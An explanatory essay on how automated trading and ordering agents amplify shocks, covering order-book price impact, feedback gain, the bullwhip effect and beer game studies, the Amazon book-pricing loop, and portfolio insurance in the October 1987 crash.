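# Cascading failures among trading and logistics agents: flash crashes and supply-chain shocks

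## How trading and ordering agents affect one another

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each participant's reaction disturbs the next participant. Cascades occur in financial markets and supply chains, where programs now make many of the decisions. An agent is a program that decides and acts for its owner, whether it follows one fixed rule or uses a large language model to decide. Trading agents send buy and sell orders to a market, and ordering agents decide how much stock a firm orders from its supplier. Both respond to numbers that other agents have just changed. A trading agent responds to a price that another trade moved a moment ago, and a factory's ordering agent responds to orders that a shop's agent placed that morning.

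The two standard examples are the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely at each step from the shop back to the factory, and the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the same afternoon. Most participants were following rules that looked sensible from their own position. Understanding how such rules can together cause a crash requires some knowledge of how markets set prices and how shops restock.

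### How a sale moves a price

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A trader adds an offer to the list by submitting a limit order, which sets the worst price the trader will accept and may never be filled. To trade immediately, a trader submits a market order, which is matched with the best offers on the list.

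Suppose the cheapest seller of some share asks $10.02, and the buyers' side of the book looks like this:

| Price offered | Shares wanted | Total sold by this point | Best offer left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | 300 | $9.98 |
| $9.98 | 200 | 500 | $9.90 |
| $9.90 | 400 | 900 | $9.50 |
| $9.50 | 100 | 1,000 | none |

A market order to sell 100 shares trades at $10.00 and leaves the highest buy offer at that price. A market order to sell 1,000 shares uses up every row, leaving no buyers. The first 300 shares sell for $10.00 each and the last 100 for $9.50 each, and the average is about $9.91. The latest price is now 5% lower, although nothing has happened to the company.

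Price impact is the price change caused by a given amount of buying or selling. Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far. Gould and colleagues use the economist Albert Kyle's three properties of a liquid market: a narrow gap between the best buying and selling prices (2 cents here), many shares on the list, and a quick recovery after a shock that carried no information.

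Market makers supply much of that liquidity. A market maker stands ready to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02, and earns the difference. It risks getting stuck with shares nobody wants and trading with somebody who knows more. Both risks grow when prices swing, so market makers widen the gap or withdraw their offers. This leaves a thinner book, so the next order can move the price further. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (Bouchaud, 2010) treats this loop between the gap and the size of price swings as a cause of sudden jumps.

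Real order books are thin. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo, 2008) estimates that the standing orders for a large US company at any instant amount to only about 1% of a day's trading. A fund that wants 1% of such a company therefore needs at least 100 to 1,000 separate trades, by the paper's estimate, and has to spread them over several days. The price impact of these large, split-up orders grows on average with the square root of their size, so four times the shares move the price about twice as far. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) calls this pattern ubiquitous, though theorists still disagree about its cause. When a seller cannot wait, the price impact does not taper off with size in this way. In the table, the first 300 shares lower the best offer by 2 cents and the next 600 lower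 it by another 48.

One sale can also set off others. Many investors leave a stop order with their broker, which is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. It then becomes a market order, and *Understanding Order Types*, a guide from the US markets regulator, the SEC, warns that the sale price can differ significantly from the chosen one. Suppose an investor in the example has a stop order for 200 shares at $9.60. The trade at $9.50 triggers it, and 200 more shares go on sale in a market that has just run out of buyers. This is forced selling, which means a sale that a rule, a loss limit or a lender requires whatever the price.

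### How a shop restocks

A shop also has a cushion in its inventory, the goods it has on hand. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week and buys from a single supplier with a lead time of three weeks, the time between ordering goods and receiving them. Every Monday, 100 units arrive, the ordering agent counts 200 on the shelf, and it orders another 100. The shop's supply line, the units it has ordered but not yet received, is then 300.

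Then, for one week, customers want 250 units. The shop sells the 200 it has and owes 50, which is its backlog of unfilled orders. On Monday the usual 100 arrive. The shop gives 50 to the waiting customers and puts 50 on the shelf, which is 150 short of normal. The agent orders 250, the usual 100 plus the missing 150.

This order is correct, but the extra goods are three weeks away, so the following Monday the shelf is still 150 units short. An agent that counts only the stock on the shelf orders 250 again that Monday and the next. It has then ordered 450 extra units to fill a gap of 150. When everything has arrived, the shelf holds 500 units instead of 200, and the agent orders nothing for five weeks. An agent that also counted units already on order would have ordered 250 once and then gone back to ordering 100.

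The supplier sees the shop's orders but not its customers' demand. The orders run at two and a half times the normal level for three weeks, return to normal for one week, and then stop. If the supplier's own ordering agent treats the surge as a lasting rise in demand, it will order more materials, passing the swing on to the supplier's own suppliers. A supplier that cannot keep up will deliver late, which leaves the shop short of stock for longer and may prompt still more orders.

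### Feedback gain

The strength of such a loop comes down to one number. Feedback gain, written *g*, is the size of the further move that one unit of movement provokes. If a 1% fall in a share price leads to sales that push the price down by another 0.5%, the gain is 0.5. That second fall provokes a third of 0.25%, and so on. For a first shock of size *s*, the total is

*s* + *gs* + *g*²*s* + *g*³*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *g*), provided that *g* is below 1.

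With a gain of 0.5, an initial 1% fall grows to 2%. With a gain of 0.9 it grows to 10%, and with 0.95 to 20%, so small increases in gain matter most just below 1. At a gain of exactly 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and above 1 every round adds more. In either case, the total fall has no limit in the model. In a real market, the fall eventually stops because sellers run out of shares, bargain hunters arrive, or the exchange stops trading.

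In a market, the gain is the number of shares sold in response to a 1% fall, multiplied by the percentage by which each share sold lowers the price. If each 1% fall triggers stop orders for 5,000 shares, and every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by 0.1%, the gain is 0.5. If buyers then withdraw and every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by 0.2%, the gain rises to 1, even though no selling rule has changed. The formula's main weakness is that it holds the gain *g* fixed, while a real fall uses up the standing buy orders that were keeping *g* low.

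Traders can raise the gain by overestimating what other traders know. Bouchaud and colleagues describe two traders who make this mistake about each other. The first buys on some news and the price rises. The second takes the rise as a sign of valuable information and buys too much, which the first then takes as new information. If each reaction multiplies the whole move so far by a factor *a*, the process is unstable whenever *a* is above 1, and neither trader can work out the right value of *a* from the price alone.

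*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimates a quantity closely related to the gain, the average number of price changes that one price change directly triggers. It uses trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between 1998 and 2010. The estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards, which would mean that outside information accounted for fewer than 30% of price changes in those later years. The method ignores the size and direction of price changes, so the estimate describes how much activity the market generates itself and cannot be used to forecast how far prices will fall. The model is also random, whereas the formula above is deterministic. At a value of exactly 1, any single chain of reactions in the model still dies out eventually, even though the average chain length is infinite.

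Bouchaud and his co-workers found similar evidence by looking for minutes in which a share moved at least four times as much as it recently had. There were seven or eight of these jumps a day for each share, but only one news item about the company every three days. Market-wide news explained only a few more. Private information could explain some of the others, but Bouchaud doubts it, because a trader with a secret would buy slowly to avoid revealing it.

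### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million book

A gain above 1 is easiest to see with only two agents. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes watching the page for the following week and working out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Sellers commonly undercut a competitor slightly, but charging 27% more is unusual. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and that, if its better customer rating brought in an order, it would buy profnath's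 copy and keep the difference.

Each rule is harmless if the other seller's price stays fixed. If bordeebook had stayed at $100, profnath would have settled at $99.83, and if profnath had stayed at $100, bordeebook would have settled at about $127.06. But no pair of prices above zero satisfies both rules, so the sellers kept repricing. Each daily round multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the prices rose by nearly 27% a day and doubled about every three days. At that rate, the price would take roughly seven weeks to rise from $135 to the peak of $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April.

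The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook followed to $134.97. The pricing rules seem to have stayed in place, and *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) records that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. Neither program had an upper limit, which would have stopped the climb at whatever price its owner set. The episode was harmless because buyers could decline, but a firm with a stop order or a factory that needs a part often cannot.

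### Faults, shared systems and amplification

People use the word "cascade" for almost any failure that reaches many firms, which lumps together problems with different causes and solutions.

Sometimes a problem comes from a single faulty agent. If a shop's program misreads 100 as 1,000 and orders ten times what it needs, the supplier may suffer too, but the problem ends when somebody switches the program off and cancels the order.

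Many agents can fail at once when a system they all rely on fails. On the evening of 12 December 2014, goods from many independent sellers on Amazon's UK site went on sale for as little as a penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that one video-games retailer had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one event causes several failures that are "not consequences of each other", according to an international standard quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure*. Spare capacity then helps less than it seems to. For example, a firm with two suppliers has little protection against a software failure if both depend on the same software.

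Sometimes every agent works as its owner intended, but their reactions amplify one another, as the booksellers' did. With nothing to repair, the remedy is to reduce the amplification by capping prices, limiting how much an agent may sell, or slowing the agents' responses. A useful test is whether the second agent would have failed if the first had done nothing. It would have if the cause was a shared system, but not if it was amplification.

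Real events can combine a software fault with prices reacting to one another. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described the RepricerExpress fault as a "self-reinforcing loop", which suggests that each price cut may have triggered others after the tool went wrong.

Agents built on language models make it more likely that shared blind spots and simultaneous reactions will occur together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes "model monoculture", in which agents share an underlying model and its blind spots, from "destabilising dynamics", in which a surge follows when many agents respond to the same signal at once. Model monoculture can contribute to destabilising dynamics. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) warns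 that if a handful of models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents, the agents may all try to sell at once. In that case, the common model both spreads a common mistake and increases the selling that a given fall in price provokes, which raises the gain of the feedback loop.

### Seconds and weeks

The arithmetic of gain applies to both markets and supply chains, but they differ in speed and in the lasting effects of a failure. In late 2007, by Bouchaud and colleagues' count, Apple's shares traded about six times a second, while traders added, changed or withdrew orders about a hundred times a second. Filimonov and Sornette found that the price of the main S&P 500 futures contract changed 194 times in a single second during the 2010 crash. Nobody can supervise trading at that speed by watching a screen, so any safeguard has to be set up beforehand and work automatically.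 In the earlier example, the shop's orders go wrong over three Mondays, so its manager has time to phone the supplier if anyone notices that the agent is placing the same correction for the third time.

Share prices can recover faster than supplies of goods. A share price is the price of the latest trade, so it can return to its old level within minutes once buyers place new bids. People who sold at the bottom keep their losses unless the exchange cancels the trades. Missing goods have to be made and shipped, which takes at least one lead time even if confidence has returned. A factory that lacks one component may stand idle until then with every other part in stock.

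## How ordering rules amplify demand along a supply chain, 1958–2012

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the bullwhip effect in 1958, long before it had that name, and developed the idea in his 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics*. He simulated chains of firms in which each firm orders from the next, with delays in passing on orders and shipping goods. In these simulations, a modest change in retail sales could cause much larger swings in orders and production further up the chain. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) summarises his conclusion that a firm's organisation and policies can themselves cause the swings.

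Forrester's simulated firms followed ordering rules that he chose because they seemed reasonable. The simulations did not show whether real people would order the same way, or would notice the problem and stop.

### The beer game

The beer game, a board game from MIT, can help show how ordering rules amplify demand. Four players run a brewery's supply chain as its retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player receives beer from their supplier, ships what their customer has ordered, and decides how much to order. The factory brews its own beer and has no capacity limit. A player who runs out of beer carries the unfilled orders as a backlog.

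Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs its holder $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to minimize the total cost of all four positions, but the players may not discuss their orders. Only the retailer sees customer demand, by turning over a card each week.

The game begins in balance, with each player holding 12 cases in stock and ordering four a week. The only disturbance comes in week 5, when customer demand rises to eight cases a week and stays there until the end.

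Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a study that the journal *Management Science* published in 1989, analysed games played by students and executives. He collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records, which gave him 44 players. The games he dropped for bookkeeping errors tended to have slightly wilder swings, so the sample probably understates the problem a little. These are the averages:

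| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order, in cases | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Week of the highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |

The variance of orders, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, grew at every stage. Customers wanted four more cases of beer a week, but at the peak the factory was brewing 28 more. The players first ran up backlogs, then cut their orders sharply when the beer they had ordered arrived all at once.

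The average team's costs were $2,028. The game is too complex for anyone to calculate the best possible play, so Sterman compared the teams with a simulated team that had only the information the players had and followed a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. The simulated team spent $204. The average team therefore spent about ten times as much as it needed to, and perfect play might cost even less than $204.

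### What the players overlooked

Sterman then looked for a rule that would reproduce the players' orders. He settled on this one, with a minimum order of zero:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

The first term replaces what the player expects to sell, and the rest corrects a shortage or surplus. α is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the supply line the player takes into account. β ranges from 1, for a player who counts every case on order, to 0, for one who ignores each order until the beer arrives, as the shop's agent did when it ordered 250 units three Mondays in a row.

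On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders. The best value of β was 1, but the players' average was 0.34, so a player with 30 cases on order typically behaved as if only about ten were on order. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line.

Two of the factory players illustrate the difference. One had a β of 0 and an α of 0.65. When a backlog built up, this player ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall three weeks in a row, before any of the beer had arrived. The distributor's orders had risen from four cases to 20, and the factory's rose from four to 50. The factory's stock eventually peaked at 69 cases, while the distributor was ordering about five a week. The other player had a β of about 1 and an α of 0.35. Although this player's distributor ordered as many as 50 cases, the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

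Few players realised they had caused the swings. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch what the customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, with peaks between 12 and 40 cases a week, and many were shocked to see the real pattern. They thought better forecasts of customer demand would have helped most, but even a perfect forecast would not prevent the swings if a player ignored the supply line.

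### Four causes that need no mistake

Lee and colleagues disagreed with Sterman about why orders swing more than sales. They set out to show that this can happen even when every firm makes the best decision for itself.

Lee and colleagues start with a shop that meets four conditions: past sales don't help predict future sales, the supplier never runs out, placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. The shop should then keep restocking to the same level, so each order equals what it has just sold and the supplier can see customer demand from the orders. They then drop the conditions one at a time, and each time the shop's best policy makes its orders vary more than its sales.

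A shop's orders can rise by more than its sales even when its forecasts are correct. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a week, and half of any rise or fall tends to carry over into the following week. If it sells 140 one week, it should expect to sell about 120 the next week, 110 the week after, and so on. If its supplier delivers immediately, the shop orders 140 units to replace what it sold and another 20 for the extra demand it expects, so a 40-unit rise in sales becomes a 60-unit rise in orders. If delivery takes three weeks, the shop has to allow for four weeks of higher demand, so it orders an extra 37.5 units instead of 20, and its orders rise by 77.5. The supplier may then amplify the rise again with its own forecast.

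**Order batching.** Every order involves paperwork, and a full lorry costs less per unit than a half-empty one, so firms order in occasional batches. The effect on the supplier depends on when they order. Suppose 20 shops each sell about ten units a day, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of three, and each orders every fifth day. Customers buy about 200 units a day in total, with a standard deviation of about 13. If four shops order each day, the supplier's daily orders vary no more than customers' purchases do. If the shops choose their days at random, the standard deviation of those orders rises to about 90. If they all order on Mondays, it reaches about 400, because the supplier receives orders for roughly 1,000 units that day and none for the next four. Real firms often bunch their orders. Lee and colleagues describe manufacturers that receive more than 70% of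 a month's orders in its last week, because so many customers run their planning software on the same monthly cycle.

**Price fluctuation.** When a manufacturer offers a temporary discount, a shop should buy more than it needs and store the rest. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the shop restocks to 100 units when the price is low and to 30 when it is high. After a discount, it orders nothing for several weeks, while its customers keep buying as usual. The manufacturer's own pricing therefore causes a surge in orders and then a slump.

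Suppose ten shops each need 100 units, but the factory has only 800 and rations them in proportion to orders. If every shop orders what it needs, each gets 80. If one shop orders 150 while the others order 100, it gets about 114 and the others get about 76. Every shop therefore has a reason to inflate its order. If they all order 150, each still gets 80, but the factory receives orders for 1,500 units instead of 1,000. Fear of a shortage is enough to start this, even if the shortage never comes. Lee and colleagues note that generous cancellation and return policies encourage inflated orders, since a shop that can hand back the surplus risks little.

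### Bad judgement or good reasons?

If people misjudge delays, as Sterman argues, managers need training. Training will not help much if the swings come from firms responding sensibly to their circumstances, as Lee and colleagues argue. They suggest that firms change those circumstances by giving suppliers the shops' sales figures, spreading delivery days across the week, and keeping prices steady. In a shortage, a supplier can share out goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, so that a shop gains nothing by inflating its order.

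Lee and colleagues offer another reading of the beer game. They agree, from playing it themselves, that people overlook beer already on order. But they argue that players, who don't know how customer demand will behave, have good reason to treat a rise as a sign of further increases, and that the long delays make their response larger.

That probably explains some of the over-ordering, but it cannot explain a β of 0.34. The shop in Lee and colleagues' forecasting model counts every unit on order, and so should any player who wants to keep costs down. Croson and Donohue (2003), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by having people play with a known demand pattern that did not change over time. These players had no reason to read a trend into a busy week, but they still gave too little weight to the supply line. The mistake Sterman described is therefore real, at least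 in the laboratory, but any one of the four causes can produce a bullwhip effect without it.

A programmer can make a fixed-rule ordering agent account for goods it has ordered but not yet received. If its owner has told it to keep the firm's costs down, however, the corrected agent will still respond to forecasts, order full lorryloads, stock up during discounts and inflate its orders in a shortage. Language models decide less predictably than fixed-rule agents, and researchers have since had them play the beer game.

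One firm's program also cannot track the supply line of a whole industry. Sterman thought the problem in the real economy was that competitors know their own orders and investments but not one another's, rather than that individual managers forget what they have ordered. Ten makers of electronic components may each build a factory to fill the same shortage and together create far too much capacity, even though each counted its own factory correctly. Sterman pointed out that unstable markets, including those for components, machine tools and commercial buildings, often have both long delays and this lack of information, but he had not tested the explanation on company data.

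### How much a forecast adds

*The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, calculates how much variability a common forecasting method adds. They also published the work as a journal article in 2000. The shop in their model does not know its average demand, so it uses the average of the last *p* weeks' sales as an estimate. It multiplies this estimate by the lead time, *L*, to set a target for stock on the shelf and on order. Every week it orders enough to reach the target.

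Each order has two parts. One replaces the goods just sold, and the other adjusts the stock to the new target. The target changes because the latest week enters the average and the oldest week drops out, which moves it by *L*/*p* times the difference between the two. The order is therefore

(1 + *L*/*p*) × latest week's demand − (*L*/*p*) × demand *p* weeks earlier.

If one week's demand has no connection with another's, the variance of the orders, divided by the variance of demand, is

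(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

With a lead time of two weeks and a five-week average, this comes to 1 + 0.8 + 0.32, or 2.12, so the shop's orders have more than twice the variance of its sales. Suppose it sells 100 units a week, apart from one week when it sells 150. After the busy week it orders 170. Five weeks later, when the busy week drops out of the average, it orders only 80, although it is still selling 100.

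The formula gives a minimum because many firms also hold a safety stock that depends on how wrong their recent forecasts have been, and adjusting that stock adds more variability. The calculation assumes that the supplier always delivers on time and that the shop can return unwanted goods for free, so an order can be negative. The second assumption is unrealistic, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that it had little effect on the results.

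The amplification gets worse along a chain. If each firm sees only the orders of the firm in front, each multiplies the variance it receives by at least 2.12. If all the firms can see the shop's sales, they can base their forecasts on what customers actually bought. Each firm then adds its own adjustment to the orders without exaggerating the adjustments of the firms before it. To find the variance at any stage, one puts the total of the lead times up to that point into the formula. For four firms, each with a lead time of two weeks and a five-week average, the results are:

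| Stage | Variance ratio without shared sales data | Variance ratio with shared sales data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| 4 | 20.20 | 9.32 |

Sharing the data more than halves the variance of the fourth firm's orders, but that variance is still about nine times that of customer demand. All four firms have the same information and use the same method, so their orders keep swinging only because they still change their stock targets every week.

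A firm can do more about this amplification by reacting less to recent sales. With a 20-week average instead of a five-week one, the ratio for a single stage falls from 2.12 to 1.22. If a firm's lead time doubles, it has to double the length of its average to keep the ratio the same. Many firms instead use exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks more weight and never fully drops older ones. If a firm sets it up to be as accurate as the five-week average, the ratio is about 2.87. A firm that looks for a trend where none exists also makes its orders more variable, because it has to keep revising its estimate of the trend as well.

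Average demand never changes in this basic model, so a shop that knew the average would not need to estimate it from recent sales and could order exactly what it sold. Orders vary more than sales because the shop has to make that estimate. Averaging sales over a longer period reduces the extra variability, but it would also make the shop slower to notice a real change in demand.

### What company data show

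The best-known practical example comes from Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers disposable nappies. Its managers noticed that shops' sales of nappies were fairly steady while distributors' orders varied a great deal. Chen and colleagues credit the company's executives with coining the term "bullwhip effect". We can't tell from such examples how common the effect is, because supply chains without it are rarely written about as case studies.

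*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) examined whether industries across the US economy amplify demand. An industry counted as amplifying demand if the flow of goods into it varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries generally amplified demand, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries. If swings in demand grew at every step from retailer back to manufacturer, manufacturers would face much more variable demand than retailers, but they did not.

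Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, reached a different result with data on individual firms. They used the quarterly accounts of 4,297 public US companies from 1974 to 2008 and found that 65% amplified demand. The variance of a firm's orders was 15.8% higher than that of its demand on average, but only 6.7% higher for the median firm.

Part of the disagreement comes from seasonal demand. A toy maker knows that Christmas is coming, so it can build up stock for months and keep production steadier than sales. The same firm may overreact to an unexpected rise in demand in March. The smooth response to Christmas can hide this overreaction in the firm's total figures. Cachon and colleagues studied 75 industries and found that 39 amplified demand in the raw data and 61 did in seasonally adjusted data.

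Adding firms together makes the seasonal part look larger still. Christmas comes for every toy maker at once, while one firm's surprise order often coincides with another's disappointment. An invented example with 100 identical firms shows how much this can matter:

| | Variance of sales | Variance of production |
|---|---|---|
| One firm: seasonal changes | 20 | 10 |
| One firm: surprises | 80 | 120 |
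| **One firm: total** | **100** | **130** |
| All 100 firms: seasonal changes | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| All 100 firms: surprises | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| **All 100 firms: total** | **208,000** | **112,000** |

The seasonal changes move together across firms, so adding up 100 firms multiplies the variance of these changes by 10,000, while the variance of the surprises, which are independent, grows only 100 times. Every firm in the table amplifies its demand by 30%, yet the industry appears to smooth its demand by almost half.

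Bray and Mendelson checked whether this happened in their data by combining firms into larger and larger groups. The average amplification fell from 15.8% for single firms to 5.5% for narrow industries, then to 1.2% and −1.7% for the broadest groups. Grouping firms accounts for much of the gap between the two studies. Among other differences, Cachon and colleagues used monthly data and measured growth rates, while Bray and Mendelson used quarterly data and measured amounts.

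The two studies largely agree about retailers. The average retailer in Bray and Mendelson's sample did not amplify demand, and general merchandise stores' orders were about 27% less variable than their sales. Makers of electronic equipment and industrial machinery, which are further from the final customer, amplified demand by 28% or more.

Even the firm-level effect is far smaller than one might expect from the beer game or the formula. If four firms in a row each added 15.8%, the variance would grow by about 80%, compared with twentyfold in the calculation above. The company data may miss some of the swings, however. A firm that orders too much in one week and too little in the next can look steady over a quarter. The accounts also combine all of a firm's products. They don't record orders, so Bray and Mendelson had to use production instead.

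Bray and Mendelson had to use sales in place of demand, which could have inflated their estimate of amplification. A shop that has run out of stock cannot record what its customers wanted to buy, so demand looks steadier than it was. If this were producing the result, amplification should be greatest when firms have little stock. They found the reverse, with amplification of about 24% when firms' stocks were at their highest and 13% when they were at their lowest.

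Bray and Mendelson estimated that about half of the amplification of non-seasonal demand came from changes that firms learned about less than three months ahead, as in the beer game. Another 30% came from changes that firms could see more than nine months ahead. Sharing forecasts can help suppliers prepare for those later changes, but it does little about last-minute changes to orders. A firm can reduce these by promising not to revise its orders. Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, shared sales data with its suppliers and promised not to change an order for three months after placing it. Before 2000, its response to short-notice changes had added almost 19% to the variance of its orders relative to demand, and afterwards that amplification disappeared. The promise may not explain all of that change, because average amplification across the whole sample also fell by a third between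 1974–1994 and 1995–2008.

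## Automatic selling in the crash of October 1987

Ordering rules amplify demand over weeks or months. In October 1987, many people suspected that a rule for selling shares had similarly amplified a fall in US share prices, but within days. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31% between the close of trading on Tuesday 13 October and the close on Monday 19 October. It fell 22.6% on the Monday alone, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash.

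Pension funds and other large investors used a rule called portfolio insurance to limit their losses. It led to a great deal of selling, but economists disagree about how much of the fall it caused.

### Imitating a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, so a fund that owns shares and a put option on them knows the most it can lose. McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes*, a textbook supplement, explains that too few put options on share indexes traded in 1987 for investors to protect whole portfolios this way. Funds instead imitated a put option by selling shares as prices fell and buying them as prices rose.

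Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, describes several versions of the rule, including one simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a fund has 100 and never wants to have less than 80, its floor. The difference of 20 is its cushion. The rule is to hold three times the cushion in shares, so the fund starts with 60 in shares and 40 in cash. Share prices then fall by 10%, and later by another 10%:

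| | Fund's wealth | Cushion | Value of shares held | Value the rule allows | Shares to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| After a 10% fall | 94 | 14 | 54 | 42 | 12 |
| After another 10% fall | 89.8 | 9.8 | 37.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |

The first fall costs the fund 6, and the rule then makes it sell another 12 while the market is falling, whether or not the shares have become a bargain. With a multiple of three, each 1% fall makes the fund sell about 2% of its shares. The protection also depends on the fund being able to sell as prices fall. If prices drop by a third before it can trade, its 60 in shares becomes 40 and the cushion is gone. A larger drop takes the fund below its floor.

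Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of different shares. In September 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *New 'Program' Trading Alters Face of Market* put the pension money under portfolio insurance at $30 billion. A year later it was $60–90 billion, or about 2% of the value of US shares, according to the Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). The report also found that pension funds had typically bought more shares when they took out the insurance, because they expected to be able to sell quickly. Portfolio insurance had therefore helped to push prices up before the crash.

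Two months before the crash, Grossman warned that traders learn less about future selling when investors use portfolio insurance, a trading rule that imitates a put option, than when they buy real put options. If many investors want to be out of shares before prices fall by a quarter, they bid up the price of put options, and other traders can see that heavy selling may lie ahead. A trading rule has no market price that would show this demand. Investors who might buy during a fall must decide in advance how much money to keep available. If they don't know how many funds follow the rule, they will keep too much when few do and too little when many do. Grossman did not claim that portfolio insurance was already making prices more volatile, and he thought it had benefits.

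### From Wednesday to Tuesday

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 10% for the first time in two years. Members of Congress also proposed ending tax benefits for company takeovers, which lowered the share prices of likely targets. The Dow lost 95 points that day, 57 on Thursday and 108 on Friday.

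Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $530 million of shares on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. The Task Force calculated that their rules required at least $12 billion of sales by the weekend, but they had made less than $4 billion. One fund that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could predict these sales, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had finished.

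The futures traded in Chicago and most of the shares in New York. Index arbitrageurs connected the two markets by buying either futures or shares, whichever were cheaper, and selling the other. When selling by portfolio insurers pushed the price of futures below the value of the shares, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the selling to New York. They sent their share orders through the New York Stock Exchange's automated system, DOT.

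On Monday morning, sell orders were so numerous that many of the exchange's specialists, the dealers who made the market in particular shares, did not open trading for the first hour. The share indexes therefore still used Friday's prices for many companies. Futures looked very cheap by comparison, so arbitrageurs placed orders to sell shares, planning to buy futures afterwards. When the shares opened much lower, the arbitrageurs realised that most of the discount had come from out-of-date prices. They rushed to buy futures, and both markets rallied.

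The insurers' sales overwhelmed the rally from about 11:40. One fund sold 13 batches of shares, each worth almost $100 million, before stopping at about two o'clock. By then DOT was overloaded. Traders entered orders for 396 million shares that day, and at times the printers on the trading floor could not keep up. Sellers often got prices very different from those available when they placed their orders. Arbitrageurs could no longer rely on selling shares at a known price, so many stopped buying futures too.

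Arbitrage had been spreading the insurers' selling, but its breakdown made matters worse. Futures lost some of their main buyers and fell far below the value of the shares. Many insurers were allowed to sell only futures, so they kept selling them at a deep discount, while many share investors were not allowed to buy them. People who might have bought shares took the low futures price as a sign that shares would fall further. The Dow dropped almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes of trading. Over the day, S&P 500 futures fell 29%.

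Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures on Monday, more than 40% of futures trading excluding trades by market makers. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares. The specialists bought less than $500 million of shares on balance, and in a sample of 50 large companies, 30% of specialists were net sellers.

Margin calls, which are demands for more collateral, added to the forced selling. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes how small investors' failure to meet these calls led to further sales in the options market. Before trading opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply money to the financial system. Prices jumped at first, but futures then fell 27% in just over two hours, implying a Dow of about 1,400, compared with Monday's close of 1,738.

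At 12:15 the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, which cut most insurers off from the market. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half-hour after futures reopened. These movements suggest that the insurers were driving prices down, but companies were also announcing share buybacks, which the Task Force credited with the recovery later that afternoon. The Bank of England's *The equity market crash* (1988) connected Tuesday's recovery with a rise in a different futures contract and called the reasons "not entirely clear".

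### How $6 billion could move the market

By the Task Force's figures, a 10% fall in prices required insured funds to sell at least $12 billion of shares, or $1.2 billion for each 1% fall. The feedback gain would therefore have reached 1 if every $1 billion of sales lowered prices by about 0.83%.

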